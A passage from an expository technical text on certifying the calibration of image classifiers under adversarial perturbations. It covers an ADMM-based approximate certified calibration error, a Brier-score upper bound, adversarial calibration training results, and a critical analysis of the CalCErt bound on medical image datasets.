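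With thousands of predictions, nobody can list every arrangement. Emde and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a_im be 1 if prediction i is in bin m and 0 otherwise. The program is

maximise (1/n) Σ_m | Σ_i a_im (c_i − p̂_i) |

Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and its certified range. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is used to solve the program. The solver initially lets a prediction belong partly to several bins, then adjusts the bin assignments and the confidences in turn while increasing the penalty for breaking the rules. It took under two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, and found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than those found by gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the expected calibration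 error.

The problem isn't convex, so ADMM may miss the maximum. Any valid arrangement it finds gives a lower bound on the worst ECE within the certified ranges, but a certificate has to be an upper bound. Emde and colleagues therefore call the result the approximate certified calibration error. This result could also exceed the ECE that any real attack can cause, since the certified ranges may be too wide. It applies to the ECE estimated from the test set, which may differ from the model's true calibration error.

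We can get a strict bound from the certified Brier score. ECE can't exceed the average absolute gap between correctness and confidence, which in turn can't exceed the square root of the average squared gap. Therefore

worst-case ECE ≤ √(certified Brier score)

For the three predictions, this bound is 0.60, while the true maximum is 0.45. For the published CIFAR-10 results, the gap between the strict bound and ADMM's approximate error is the most that ADMM could have missed. For one adversarially trained model at radius 1.0, the approximate error was 56.4% and the strict bound is 60.2%, so ADMM came within 3.8 percentage points of the maximum. For another model at radius 0.05, the approximate error was 10.9% and the strict bound is 29.5%, so ADMM could have missed up to 18.6 points.

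### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also fine-tune smoothed networks with adversarial calibration training to improve their certified calibration. At each step, they search for perturbations that make calibration on a batch of images as bad as possible, then update the weights to lower the NLL on the perturbed images. One version measures calibration by the Brier score and the other by the approximate ECE.

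The table gives the approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The starting networks had already undergone adversarial training, and the second row shows the effect of simply continuing it. Each figure is the lowest among models whose certified accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the highest at that radius.

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
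|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| Further adversarial training | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| Calibration training (Brier score) | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| Calibration training (ECE) | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

At radius 1.0, the ECE version lowered the error from 56.36% to 47.08%, but further ordinary adversarial training achieved half of that improvement. At the two smallest radii, all the methods gave similar results.

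At radius 1.0, the Brier bound shows that the new models' lower worst-case ECE isn't just a result of the solver doing worse on them. The best certified Brier score with the ECE version was 24.87%, so that model's worst-case ECE is at most 49.9% within its certified ranges. The solver found at least 51.71% for every comparable model with further adversarial training, and the true maximum can't be lower than what it found. However, choosing the best of many training runs by their test scores may exaggerate the advantage.

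The method also helped at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-100 (from 60.46% to 53.11%) and on the house-number dataset SVHN (from 60.18% to 49.68%). On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1 to 2 percentage points.

Even after the improvement on CIFAR-10, a guarantee that the error stays below about 50% is weak. The guarantee also excludes images without a label certificate, and the models in the comparison were certifiably right on only 35% to 38% of all images. An L2 radius of 1.0 covers every L∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image only up to about 4.6/255, well below the usual test budget of 8/255.

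At large radii, models with higher certified accuracy tended to have worse certified calibration. Emde and colleagues suggest that this is because certified accuracy benefits from a large lead over the runner-up class, which can make a model overconfident.

### CalCErt and medical images

Smoothing needs many runs of the network for each image. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper bound that works with any differentiable classifier and needs no retraining. For each confidence bin, they bound the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under attack by

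clean gap + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L · R

The first term, the clean gap, is measured on labelled validation images. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, where m is the number of predictions in the bin and α = 0.05 is the allowed chance of error. In the third term, L is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among the bin's images, which estimates how fast confidence can change. The bound covers only predictions whose confidence is at least L · R from the edges of the bin, because the attack shouldn't move these into another bin. With a clean gap of 0.05, 200 predictions, L = 0.3 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.03, or about 0.18.

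Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets with an L2 radius of 0.1. This lets an attacker change one pixel value by about 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 100 values by 2.5 levels each. They report coverage, the share of bins in which the measured calibration error stayed below the bound. On the eight datasets where the test images resembled the training images, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99. It was much lower on three sets of organ scans whose training and test images differed, between 0.23 and 0.57 with a ResNet-18.

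Two simpler methods had coverage below 0.5 on the familiar data. They use the calibration error measured on perturbed validation images as the bound, with no margin for sampling error. We would expect the test error to exceed this bound about half the time, so CalCErt could easily outperform them. High coverage also doesn't make a bound useful, since a bound of 1 would always hold but provide no information. CalCErt's bounds are loose, and for the two smaller vision transformers on familiar data they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average.

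The bound isn't a strict certificate, because the gradient norm at an image doesn't limit how steep the confidence is nearby. Fillioux and colleagues describe the gradient norm as a first-order approximation. Suppose a two-class network's logit lead is 10 at the clean image and falls steadily to zero over a distance of 0.1. The confidence starts at 0.99995, where its curve is almost flat, so L · R gives a change of 0.0005, but the confidence falls to 0.5. An upper limit on the slope within the ball (a local Lipschitz constant) would give a strict bound, but Cohen and colleagues note that computing one is intractable for general neural networks.

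The use of Hoeffding's inequality is a more basic problem. The inequality limits the difference between accuracy on a random sample and accuracy on the population it came from. Fillioux and colleagues apply it to the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which also depends on how many labels the attacker flips.

Suppose a bin holds 10,000 predictions with probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and the top class is right 45% of the time. A tiny perturbation can swap the first two probabilities, which changes the predicted label but not the confidence. If the attacker does this to every image that was classified correctly, accuracy falls to zero and the calibration error rises from zero to 0.45. With L = 0.2 and R = 0.1, the bound is only 0.034.

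If the bound worked as intended, it should hold in about 95% of bins. On familiar data, it held in 98% to 99% of bins for the two smaller transformers under random noise, but in only 90% to 91% under FGSM and PGD. This drop is consistent with these objections, but the bound still held in 98% of bins under the basic iterative method, which also follows gradients. The sampling term may be partly responsible too. Fillioux and colleagues used one value of this term for all bins because some bins held very few images, whereas a bin with ten predictions would need a margin of 0.43.

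Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee accuracy under attack. But calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, so a bound on it must also limit how far accuracy can change. The share of each bin's predictions without a label certificate could be added to the bound, since only those labels could flip. For large networks, though, this would probably mean going back to smoothing and the computation it requires.
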